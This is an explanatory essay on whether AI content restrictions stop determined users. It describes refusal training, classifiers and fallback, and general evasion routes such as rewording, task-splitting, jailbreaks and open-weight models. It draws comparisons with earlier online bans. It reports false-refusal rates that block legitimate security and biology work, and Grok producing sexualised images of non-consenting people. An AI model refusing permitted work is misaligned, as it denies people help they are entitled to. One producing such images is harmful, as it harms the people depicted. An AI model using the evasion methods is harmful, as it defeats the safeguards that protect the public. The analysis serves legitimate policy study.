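# Do content restrictions on AI models stop determined users?

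## What content restrictions are and what it means for one to work

A content restriction is a rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must not help with a given subject or use, together with the means of enforcing it. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid help with chemical and biological weapons, malicious software, sexual material involving children, and fraud, among other things. They enforce these rules by training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and responses, and closing accounts.

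Critics say that such bans mostly get in the way of ordinary people. A determined user is someone who, after a refusal, will spend time, money or skill to get the forbidden help. Such a user looks for a workaround, which is any other way to get that help, from the same model or elsewhere. Some critics add that bans themselves push people to look for workarounds. The companies do not claim that their restrictions stop everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes refusals, blocks and bans on biological and chemical topics as a source of "meaningful friction". The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly aims for "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm from weapons of mass destruction, but does not promise to close every path. Whether a restriction works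 therefore depends on how large the obstacle is and which users face it.

### How companies build a restriction

A restriction starts as a written rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers topics from weapons and malware to spam, and it binds everyone who sends text to the company's products. Much of it depends on circumstances that a model cannot see. For example, a user may probe a computer system for weaknesses only if the owner has agreed. Anthropic may also adjust the limits in contracts with government customers. The policy forbids users from evading it by tricking the model or by opening a new account after a ban. However, a written rule stops only people who read and obey it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose newest version takes effect on November 20, likewise describes the company's rules as one part of a wider set of safeguards.

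Refusal training teaches a model to follow a content restriction. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a company writes a detailed policy and then trains the model on examples derived from it, some written by people and some generated by machine, until the model declines what the policy forbids. A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. A model can also refuse by arguing with the user, offering a harmless substitute or helping with only part of the task. These responses move the conversation from the user's stated goal to another one, which is called redirection.

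Users can get around trained refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. A narrow jailbreak works for a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of them. Companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as forbidden. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers in sequence. A fast classifier checks the topic of every conversation and sends anything that involves biological, chemical or cyber risk to a slower one, which classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if that type is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it generates an answer. If a suspicious pattern appears, the text pauses on the user's screen until another check determines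 whether to release it. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, so that a prompt that gets past one layer is less likely to get past the next.

Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones. A false refusal is a harmless request that the model refuses or a classifier blocks. Companies accept some false refusals on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this practice, which it calls a safety margin.

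After blocking a request, a company may refuse it or handle it another way. Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, which means it sends a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. After a backlash over silent downgrades, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Fallback makes statistics about blocks harder to interpret, because a blocked request may still get an answer, and for many purposes a good one.

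All of this happens while the user waits, but monitoring continues afterwards and looks at patterns across conversations. Anthropic notes in its 2025 report that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they don't need to be fast or inexpensive to run. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known material) among its detection tools. Staff may review what these tools flag, and the penalties in OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* range from a warning to the loss of the account. As a milder measure, OpenAI can switch a suspicious account to a stricter setting of Astra, in which the model declines most of the ambiguous cybersecurity requests it would normally accept.

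Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 in its January edition and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 in its July edition. These totals are weak evidence about forbidden content because they include accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. They also do not show how many of the owners opened another account.

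Finally, verified access loosens the restriction for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI has such a programme for security professionals. In OpenAI's own tests, some tasks called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under ordinary access and 92% under the vetted tier, Daybreak Blue.

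### One request, followed through the layers

In a hypothetical case, a hospital security engineer has found a flaw in the hospital's records system. Her managers doubt that it matters, so she asks Claude Fable 5 to write a working exploit that she can show them.

The usage policy allows her work because she has the owner's permission, but the classifiers don't. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign requests ("dual-use" means useful to both attackers and defenders). Exploit development is classed as high-risk dual-use. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do such work, but expects to block it until it has better ways to tell who is asking.

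Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens next. The checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text she never typed can trigger a block. Her blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. She sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus. If she switches back to Fable 5, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the same block.

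Opus has its own safeguards. If they also block her, she can edit the message and retry, or apply to Anthropic's verification programme for defensive security work. Anthropic doesn't charge her for a cyber request that Fable 5 blocks before producing any output. It would charge a biologist blocked at the same point, because it charges for early blocks in the categories where its blocking is more accurate. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

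Under the usage policy, a blocked attempt is not by itself a violation, but the monitoring systems might still flag a long run of them as one. If Anthropic bans a user by mistake, she can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Now suppose a thief who wants the hospital's records types the same words. The classifiers treat his request exactly as they treated hers. The two cases differ only at the verification stage, where someone examines who the applicant is.

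### Who asks, and where they go after a refusal

The engineer is a legitimate professional who means no harm, but the restriction stops her anyway. Most people who ask for something forbidden probably resemble neither her nor the thief. The casual asker types a request out of curiosity, boredom or momentary anger and drops it when the model declines. The persistent amateur tries again, perhaps with a trick copied from a forum, but has no special training. The skilled attacker has expertise in the forbidden subject, in handling language models, or in both. Anthropic scores the two kinds of expertise separately when it grades jailbreaks. They don't always go together, so someone who is good at jailbreaking may be unable to tell whether the instructions he has extracted would work.

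A determined user is someone who keeps trying after a refusal, whatever their motives. The term covers the persistent amateur, the skilled attacker, and the engineer if she spends her afternoon rephrasing her request.

Rewording a request is the easiest way around a restriction. In an example from Linder and colleagues, two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage differ only in the preamble. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a model should judge the technical substance of a request and disregard the user's stated purpose, since a malicious user will lie about it.

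Users can also get around that remedy by task-splitting, which means dividing a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues concede that a system that evaluates prompts one at a time will miss the accumulated risk, however well it evaluates each one, and they call for additional controls that assess risk across prompts.

A user can also switch to another provider, which may have looser rules or weaker filters, or use a search engine for some questions. Another option is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A user who runs one on their own hardware avoids a provider's classifiers and bans, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic's 2025 report also considers rarer routes, including buying a jailbreak on a black market, stealing a verified customer's credentials and stealing the model itself. The company judged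 each of these unlikely.

Displacement is the movement of a banned activity to another place, tool or method, and it can be hard to measure. Rewording a request or splitting it into smaller tasks leaves traces in the company's logs. But if someone gives up on Claude and downloads an open-weight model, their requests simply stop, and the company can't tell from its logs whether they switched models or dropped the idea.

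### Four measures and their gaps

Most tests report the share of attempts that succeed or the share that are blocked. That number depends heavily on what the testers ask. Before releasing new classifiers in 2025, Anthropic tested them on three collections of biology questions. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set, 72.3% of another and 100% of the questions from the company's own trial on planning an attack. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on the public sets, whose makers had left out the most hazardous questions. The number depends just as much on which safeguards the testers switch on. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks against complete systems, with filters on requests and answers, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of them. Success rates measured on a model without filters may therefore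 overstate what an attacker achieves against a commercial product.

The share of attempts that succeed also differs from the share of people who succeed. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, and tries are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI accounts for this in its tests against persistent attackers, where a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Attackers are less likely to succeed when they need several answers. If a project needs ten different forbidden answers and the attacker tries fifty times for each, at the same 1% rate, the chance of getting any given answer is about 40%, but the chance of getting all ten is below one in 10,000. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same trick works on question after question, which is why companies worry about universal jailbreaks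 far more than narrow ones.

Expert hours measure how long skilled testers need to find a jailbreak. This is closer to the effort a determined user needs, at least the first one to find it. Later users may need almost no effort if the finder posts the method online. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accordingly scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort of using it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks against its weapons safeguards would be available on 10 to 20% of days or fewer. Expert hours also depend on the testers' working conditions. For example, OpenAI showed outside testers of Astra which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, information that ordinary attackers do not get. Expert hours do not measure the quality of the answers a jailbreak produces.

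Uplift, which does take the quality of the answers into account, is what a person can do with the model's help beyond what they could do with other available tools. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a small trial that measured it. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology had two or three days to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group of eight had only internet search, a second had a model without safeguards, and a third had a safeguarded model plus a jailbreak that an expert had built for it. The group using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, which suggests that the jailbreak made the answers worse while getting them past the filters. The groups were very small, though, and writing a plan doesn't show that someone could carry it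 out in a laboratory. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

Uplift can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

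Content restrictions also hinder other users when a model refuses harmless requests. These false refusals tend to rise as a filter tightens. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

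An average rate of false refusals doesn't show which users are most affected, and it leaves out researchers who had already stopped asking. Someone who asks Fable 5 about recipes may never trigger a biology classifier, while Anthropic advises professional biologists not to use the model for research for now. The company revised that classifier in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the classifier will trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

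### An invented example

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a model for something forbidden, that 100 of them are determined, and that the restriction stops 99% of the casual askers and 20% of the determined ones.

| | Ask | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual askers | 9,900 | 9,801 | 99 |
| Determined users | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,821 | 179 |

The restriction blocks 98% of the people who ask. If the determined users are the ones who might do harm, it blocks only 20% of the people it is meant to stop. Both figures are correct, and a company could quote the first and its critics the second in good faith. Determined users make up 1% of those who ask but 45% of those who get through.

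The overall share of askers blocked barely changes when the company makes the improvement that matters most, which is stopping more determined users. If it blocks 60% of them rather than 20%, the number who get through falls from 80 to 40. That halves the danger, but the share of all askers blocked rises only from 98.2% to 98.6%. Blocking every casual asker instead would raise that share to 99.2% without stopping any more determined users.

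The table has no row for harmless requests. If the same model receives a million of them and wrongly refuses 1%, it refuses 10,000 harmless requests, which equals the total number of requests for forbidden content.

The assumption that harm comes from determined users is reasonable for a biological weapon, where Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It is wrong for a faked nude photograph of a classmate, which takes only one request, so a casual user who gets the picture can do the harm the same afternoon. For a restriction on such images, the 98% is the more informative of the two figures.

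## Earlier online bans and where their users went

People who doubt that content restrictions stop determined users usually rely on an argument about displacement. It has four premises:

1. Demand survives the ban. People who wanted the forbidden thing still want it.
2. Substitutes exist, either another supplier or a hidden route to the same one.
3. Switching to a substitute takes little time, money or skill.
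4. The ban itself teaches people that workarounds exist, or annoys them into looking for one.

If people still want what was banned and can find cheap substitutes, determined users will switch and the ban will stop only the less determined ones. If bans also provoke people, a ban could increase the number of determined users.

Critics of other online laws have made the same argument. The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* claims that a French law drove the activity it targeted "further underground". George Ford of the Phoenix Center, another US think tank, suspects that age checks on pornography sites burden adults more than minors. He thinks minors are especially good at using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else.

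In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that little prevents banned AI users from moving elsewhere if they want to, though they do not predict that users will. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking its terms. Henderson and Lemley think the companies would struggle to win. A licence normally depends on copyright, and the companies probably hold no copyright in a model's parameters or output. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not cover someone who gets a model's output from another user. US anti-hacking law is little help either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that breaking a site's rules while lawfully using it does not count as unauthorised access.

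They want "statutory provisions, not private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They accept that this leaves companies with fewer tools against misuse, but worry that enforceable terms would deter honest research and restrain competitors. Unlike a company's terms, which cover only its own customers, a law against a harmful use would apply whichever model someone used.

Most of their case concerns lawsuits, but a company can close an account or block a request without going to court. They also say that technical safeguards offer little resistance to misuse. However, they wrote in December 2024, before Anthropic released the classifiers described in its 2025 report, and the attacks in the research they cite mostly targeted models' trained refusals. For several earlier bans, researchers have measured whether users could and did move elsewhere.

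### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to confirm that each visitor is an adult, using government identification or something comparable. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors, including adults. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, have a Czech parent company and carried on as before. Pornhub users therefore had the kind of alternatives that the displacement argument relies on. They could go to a rival with a similar library of free videos, or use a VPN to appear to be in a state without the law.

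Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, tracked the response through Google searches. They needed to estimate what people in each state would have searched for without the law, and used a method called synthetic control. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier version of the study, explain it with Louisiana, the first state to act. The method mixes data from states without such a law, giving some more weight than others, until the mix closely matches Louisiana's searches before the law. The mix then serves as a stand-in for a Louisiana that never passed it. For all the states together, the team used a more general version that estimates trends common to the states and how strongly each state follows them. In both versions the result is a simple difference:

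effect of the law = average of (searches observed − searches predicted without the law)

Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, searches for VPNs by 23.6% and searches for the word "porn" by 4.3%. The team registered its predictions in advance, but it had already seen Louisiana's data by then. The pattern also held across 3,200 estimates that varied choices such as the start date. Texas provides a further check, because litigation delayed its law and searches for Pornhub dropped only after the courts let the law stand and the site withdrew.

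The percentages do not measure how much viewing stopped. Each is relative to a different starting level, so the rise for XVideos can't be subtracted from the fall for Pornhub. Google also infers a searcher's state from the internet connection, so someone in Texas who searches for Pornhub through a VPN may be counted in another state. This would make the fall look larger than it was.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Panel members had installed software that logged which sites they visited and for how long, and using a VPN did not change their recorded location. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

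Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites, about 50 had gone to sites that never restricted access, and the laws gave those viewers no reason to change. Another 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Ten hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and the last ten were no longer spent on pornography sites.

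The displacement argument concerns only people who met a barrier, who accounted for about 50 hours of viewing on sites that restricted access. About 59% of that viewing stayed on those sites, 21% moved to a competitor and 21% stopped, so a determined viewer had little trouble continuing. But some people who encounter a ban do give up, since the viewing that stopped did so even though a free substitute was a few clicks away.

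Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been blocked for them, but some of that time may have been spent reading the block notice. They also could not see private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, whereas most people watch pornography on phones. The figures measure hours rather than people, and a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the viewing. If those users were more willing than others to set up a VPN, most of the viewing hours could remain even if most people had stopped.

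The study's panel consisted of adults, whom the laws allow to watch, so its evidence about minors is indirect. That evidence is also inconclusive. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less viewing than those aged 25 to 44 and apparently used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would also bypass the block. However, viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, and children probably did some of that viewing.

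### Forums that had to move

Switching sites is harder for members of an online community than for pornography viewers, because community members need others to move with them. Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums, closed several forums in 2015 under a new harassment policy. One was r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for posting pictures of overweight people to mock them, which had more than 150,000 subscribers. Another was a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers.

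Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed the 25,558 accounts that had posted at least five times in either forum. They matched each one with an account of similar age, reputation score and number of posts from similar forums that had stayed open, and compared how the two groups changed after the closures.

After r/fatpeoplehate closed, 21.2% of its members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of the matched accounts. For the racist forum, the figures were 19.3% and 15.7%. The members who stayed posted about as often as their matches, but their use of hateful words fell, relative to the matched accounts, by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Those figures come from short lists of 18 and 23 words that the researchers judged clearly hateful. With a longer, automatically generated list, the drop for the racist forum was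 only 59%. Neither method would count new insults that members had switched to.

Former members became more active in hundreds of other Reddit forums, but the researchers found no significant increase in hateful words there, from either the newcomers or the existing members. Some users set up copycat forums within days, but within a few weeks Reddit had closed them or they had died out. The ban worked on Reddit, since people who wanted a forum for such abuse could no longer find one there.

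Reddit's ban worked less well for the internet as a whole. Members of r/fatpeoplehate regrouped on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, where the researchers found 1,536 usernames identical to those of the forum's members. The researchers concede that Reddit's actions "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful".

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied what happened when two Reddit communities moved to websites their leaders had built. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

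Both communities shrank when they moved to the sites their leaders had prepared. The number of accounts that posted fell by about half for The_Donald, from 80,002 to 38,510, and by about seven-eighths for Incels, from 18,088 to 2,270. Fewer new people joined as well. Some of the missing members may have gone to other sites, or to a second Reddit forum that reportedly became popular after the Incels ban.

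The bans seem to have reduced the number of users much more than the number of posts. Trend lines fitted before and after each move show a sudden drop in daily posts, equal to 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, but posting then picked up. Over the full 120 days, the new Trump site carried about 2.7 million posts and comments, compared with just under 3 million on Reddit beforehand. The new Incels site carried about 411,000, compared with 358,000 on Reddit. These totals are rough, because the Reddit archive has gaps, r/Incels had been growing quickly, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd probably raised activity on the Trump site.

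### Whether a ban provokes people

Part of the displacement argument is that bans make people look for ways around them. People do seem to have learned about VPNs because of the pornography laws. More than half of the three-month rise in VPN searches came in the first month, as one would expect if people searched once, installed a VPN and had no reason to search again. Lang and colleagues had predicted such a rise, partly because they thought the laws would draw attention to privacy tools.

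There is little sign that the laws increased demand for pornography, even if some people learned about workarounds. Brown and colleagues found that total time on pornography sites fell by about 8%. They also found no meaningful shift to sites outside the 25 most popular, contrary to the fear that bans push people towards fringe sites.

The evidence on whether Reddit's bans angered members into posting more is mixed. Average posts per person rose on both new websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then matched 8,651 members of The_Donald and 286 of Incels who had kept the same username. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move. The average had risen because less committed members had stayed behind. The most active quarter cut their posting to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, although some of that drop would be expected without any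 ban, since people selected for an exceptionally busy period tend to be less busy later. The matched accounts made up only about a fifth of users on the new Trump site and 13% on the new Incels site, so the study provides weaker evidence about members who changed their names.

The tone worsened in one of the two communities. The researchers used an automated score to find toxic posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminists. Among matched members of The_Donald, the share of such posts rose by about a third, while Incels showed no significant change. The increase could be due to resentment of the ban, or to the loss of Reddit's moderators, who had removed the worst posts. Similarly, an AI company can no longer monitor or limit what a banned user does once that person moves to another service.

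### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, because critics of locks, cameras and better lighting often object that offenders will go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in particular situations, which included 574 separate checks for side effects. Crime appeared to move in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the target of the measure, an effect that criminologists call diffusion of benefits. When crime did move, less was displaced on average than was prevented.

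These rates are approximate. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, a weaker standard than proof, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. The center recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of policing in small areas, reached a similar conclusion. It found displacement "far from inevitable" and a spread of benefits more likely, although the researchers could not test all of their findings statistically.

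The reviews are evidence against the assumption that people who meet a barrier always go elsewhere. A burglar who meets a locked door has to find another house, travel there and accept a new risk of being caught, and many burglaries may not be worth the trouble. Switching to another pornography site involves almost none of that effort or risk.

### When friction is enough

Demand persisted after all the online bans, though some people gave up each time. Substitutes were available for pornography and on the internet as a whole, but not inside Reddit once the company had closed the copycat communities. Someone watching pornography alone could switch easily, but a community had more difficulty because it needed its members. The pornography laws made people aware of workarounds, but none of the studies shows that a ban made people want what was banned more.

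Restrictions therefore worked best where the substitute was worse than the original. A banned forum that moves to a new website has few readers there and struggles to recruit, so casual members drift away. For many Pornhub viewers, XVideos was just as good, and a VPN let them keep using Pornhub itself. Enforcement also has to cover the obvious alternatives. Brown and colleagues discuss a proposal to have phones and computers pass on a user's verified age, which could make VPNs less useful for evading the laws. The proposal would not affect sites that ignore the laws. Florida and other states have since sued XVideos and XNXX.

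Whether a ban works also depends on its purpose. Reddit wanted less hateful material on its site, so every member who left or changed their language helped. A state that wants fewer minors to see pornography can count a partial reduction as a partial success. Inconvenience alone is a poor defence when a few determined people can do most of the harm, because they are the most likely to make the effort to move elsewhere.

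The age-verification laws also complicate Henderson and Lemley's preference for statutes. They were statutes, but people still got around them, because the laws put the duty on websites and the states had difficulty enforcing it abroad. Viewers who used a VPN also had little reason to fear punishment. A statute against misusing AI could instead penalise the person who does the harm. It would still apply if that person switched models, but the authorities would have to find them, often after the damage was done.

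### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike a visitor to a blocked website, a user whose request an AI model refuses is still in the conversation and can keep trying. None of the studies of earlier bans measured that kind of persistence. Restrictions on AI models could be easier to work around than the Reddit results suggest, because the user does not have to leave the service or persuade anyone else to come along.

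Bypassing an AI model's restrictions may yield less than bypassing a website's block. A VPN gives viewers the videos that the site withheld, while the jailbreak in Anthropic's small trial gave no clear advantage over internet search. An AI company can also fix a weakness it discovers or close the user's account, whereas Pornhub had no evident way to stop viewers from using VPNs.

Substitutes vary more in AI than in pornography. An open-weight model altered to stop refusing may be good enough for a crude phishing email or a faked photograph. For a task that only the most capable models can do, a user who switches to a weaker model loses capability, much as an Incels member lost most of his audience. How well a restriction works therefore depends on the task and on the gap between the restricted model and the best freely available one, which changes with every release.

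The users also have different reasons to hide. Watching pornography is legal for adults, and the millions who do it had no reason beyond embarrassment to conceal their interest. Someone who wants help with a weapon risks prison and may worry that the AI company keeps a record of the conversation. That fear could discourage some people from trying, or send careful ones straight to a model running on their own computer. Search data and browsing panels can measure the habits of a large population, but they are of little use for counting a few people who are trying to stay hidden.

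## Grok's limits on sexualised images, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When users address Grok's account on X, its replies, including any pictures, appear as public posts. Outsiders could therefore count much of what people did with it there in January 2026, which is rarely possible with an AI model. Grok also has its own app and website, where users decide whether to share what they make.

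In August 2025 xAI added a setting for adult content to the website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that more and more people on X asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real people during December. On December 29, X introduced a feature for altering photographs, Newswav reports. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) traces the surge to December 31, when Musk posted Grok pictures of his own. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

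### How researchers counted the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days from December 29. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and sorted them with the help of AI. Of the 20,000, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The center also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 across all the images posted.

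With a sample that large, chance alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is based on far fewer images, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in sorting could matter more, since neither software nor a person can reliably judge age from a picture. The center's broad definition also included anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing, including swimwear, whether or not they had consented, so the 3 million is not a count of illegal images.

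Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to identify women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised pictures of women. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, had counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the center's at about 11,400. The three counts covered different days and used different definitions, so differences of that size are unsurprising.

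### What xAI and X restricted

xAI made its first change on January 9 (January 8 in Conger and colleagues' account), when Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. The company wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to DW. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* saw an attempt to sell subscriptions to the people who wanted such pictures. The standalone app stayed free, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that people had found easy ways past the paywall within hours.

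On January 14, X announced two more limits, which also applied to subscribers. Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In countries where such images are illegal, X would also stop users from generating them through Grok's account or the version of Grok built into X. The UK was one of those countries, and Grok refused users there who tried, according to TechSpot (2026). Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break the new moderation.

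Accounts differ on when xAI extended the restrictions to Grok's standalone app and website. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says xAI did so after it opened an investigation into X in January. xAI's lawyers later told a Dutch court that strict safeguards took effect on January 20. But Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the restrictions did not cover the app or the website.

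### Retests after the limits

After the January 14 announcement, nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. They invented scenarios in which the person pictured had not consented. The Independent published the results in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Grok produced a sexualised image in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between January 14 and 16, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable.

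Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. Even if it had not, a gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. Other failed attempts produced no answer, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, so some of the failures may have been faults rather than safeguards. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their success rates may not hold for such requests.

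OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request when the reporters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies."

AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19 and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Some of the material showed politicians or people who appeared to be minors, and the group reported it to the French authorities. Its brief does not explain how it selected the conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how most people used Grok, but it does show that such images were still available. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, that users could avoid the limits on X by going to Grok's website or its separate image tool. Grok refused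 the one attempt Euronews made itself, on January 20, but this is weak evidence that the limits had improved, because Grok had also failed to comply in about a quarter of Reuters' attempts.

### Whether the total fell

The retests measured how often requests succeeded. However, a restriction that fails most of the time in tests can still reduce the number of images if fewer people ask for them. The public counts suggest that this happened on X.

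Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but their nine-day count ends on the day it began, so they have no comparable figure for the days afterwards. Data from AI Forensics allow a rough estimate. Verified users, who generally pay for X, made 22% of the images in that data before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept up their earlier pace and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The true fall may have been smaller, because some people probably did subscribe.

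Evidently, few people used the easy ways around the paywall to return to Grok's public account, since unverified users no longer made a sizeable share of its images. These data would not include people who moved to the free app.

The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from around half of those AI Forensics collected between December 25 and January 1 to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Unless Grok was posting more images overall than in late December, the number of such pictures had fallen by about four-fifths or more. Much of that drop came before X announced its technical blocks, so xAI may have tightened the system before saying so, or the remaining subscribers may have wanted different pictures. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement, Grok's account largely ignored the requests that X had ruled out but still complied with some milder variants.

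None of these counts covers private use of the app and website. Some people probably moved there, and they may have made as many images as before. Even so, the limits would have helped the victims somewhat. On X, 95% of posts addressing Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a woman could find a sexualised picture of herself beneath her own photograph, where her followers would see it too. Her followers do not see a picture made in the app unless the user shares it.

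The paywall also stopped non-subscribers from using the tool for harmless images. About 35% of the images in the center's sample were not sexualised. Subscribers who wanted to humiliate someone could continue until the technical blocks were introduced. Those blocks targeted abuse much more precisely, although the studies did not measure how many innocent requests they stopped.

### Users who needed no workaround

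Most of the people who made these images needed no skill. AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough, without any workaround. But xAI's lawyers later argued in the Dutch case that no company can guarantee that such images will never appear, because malicious users keep finding ways past the safeguards, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026).

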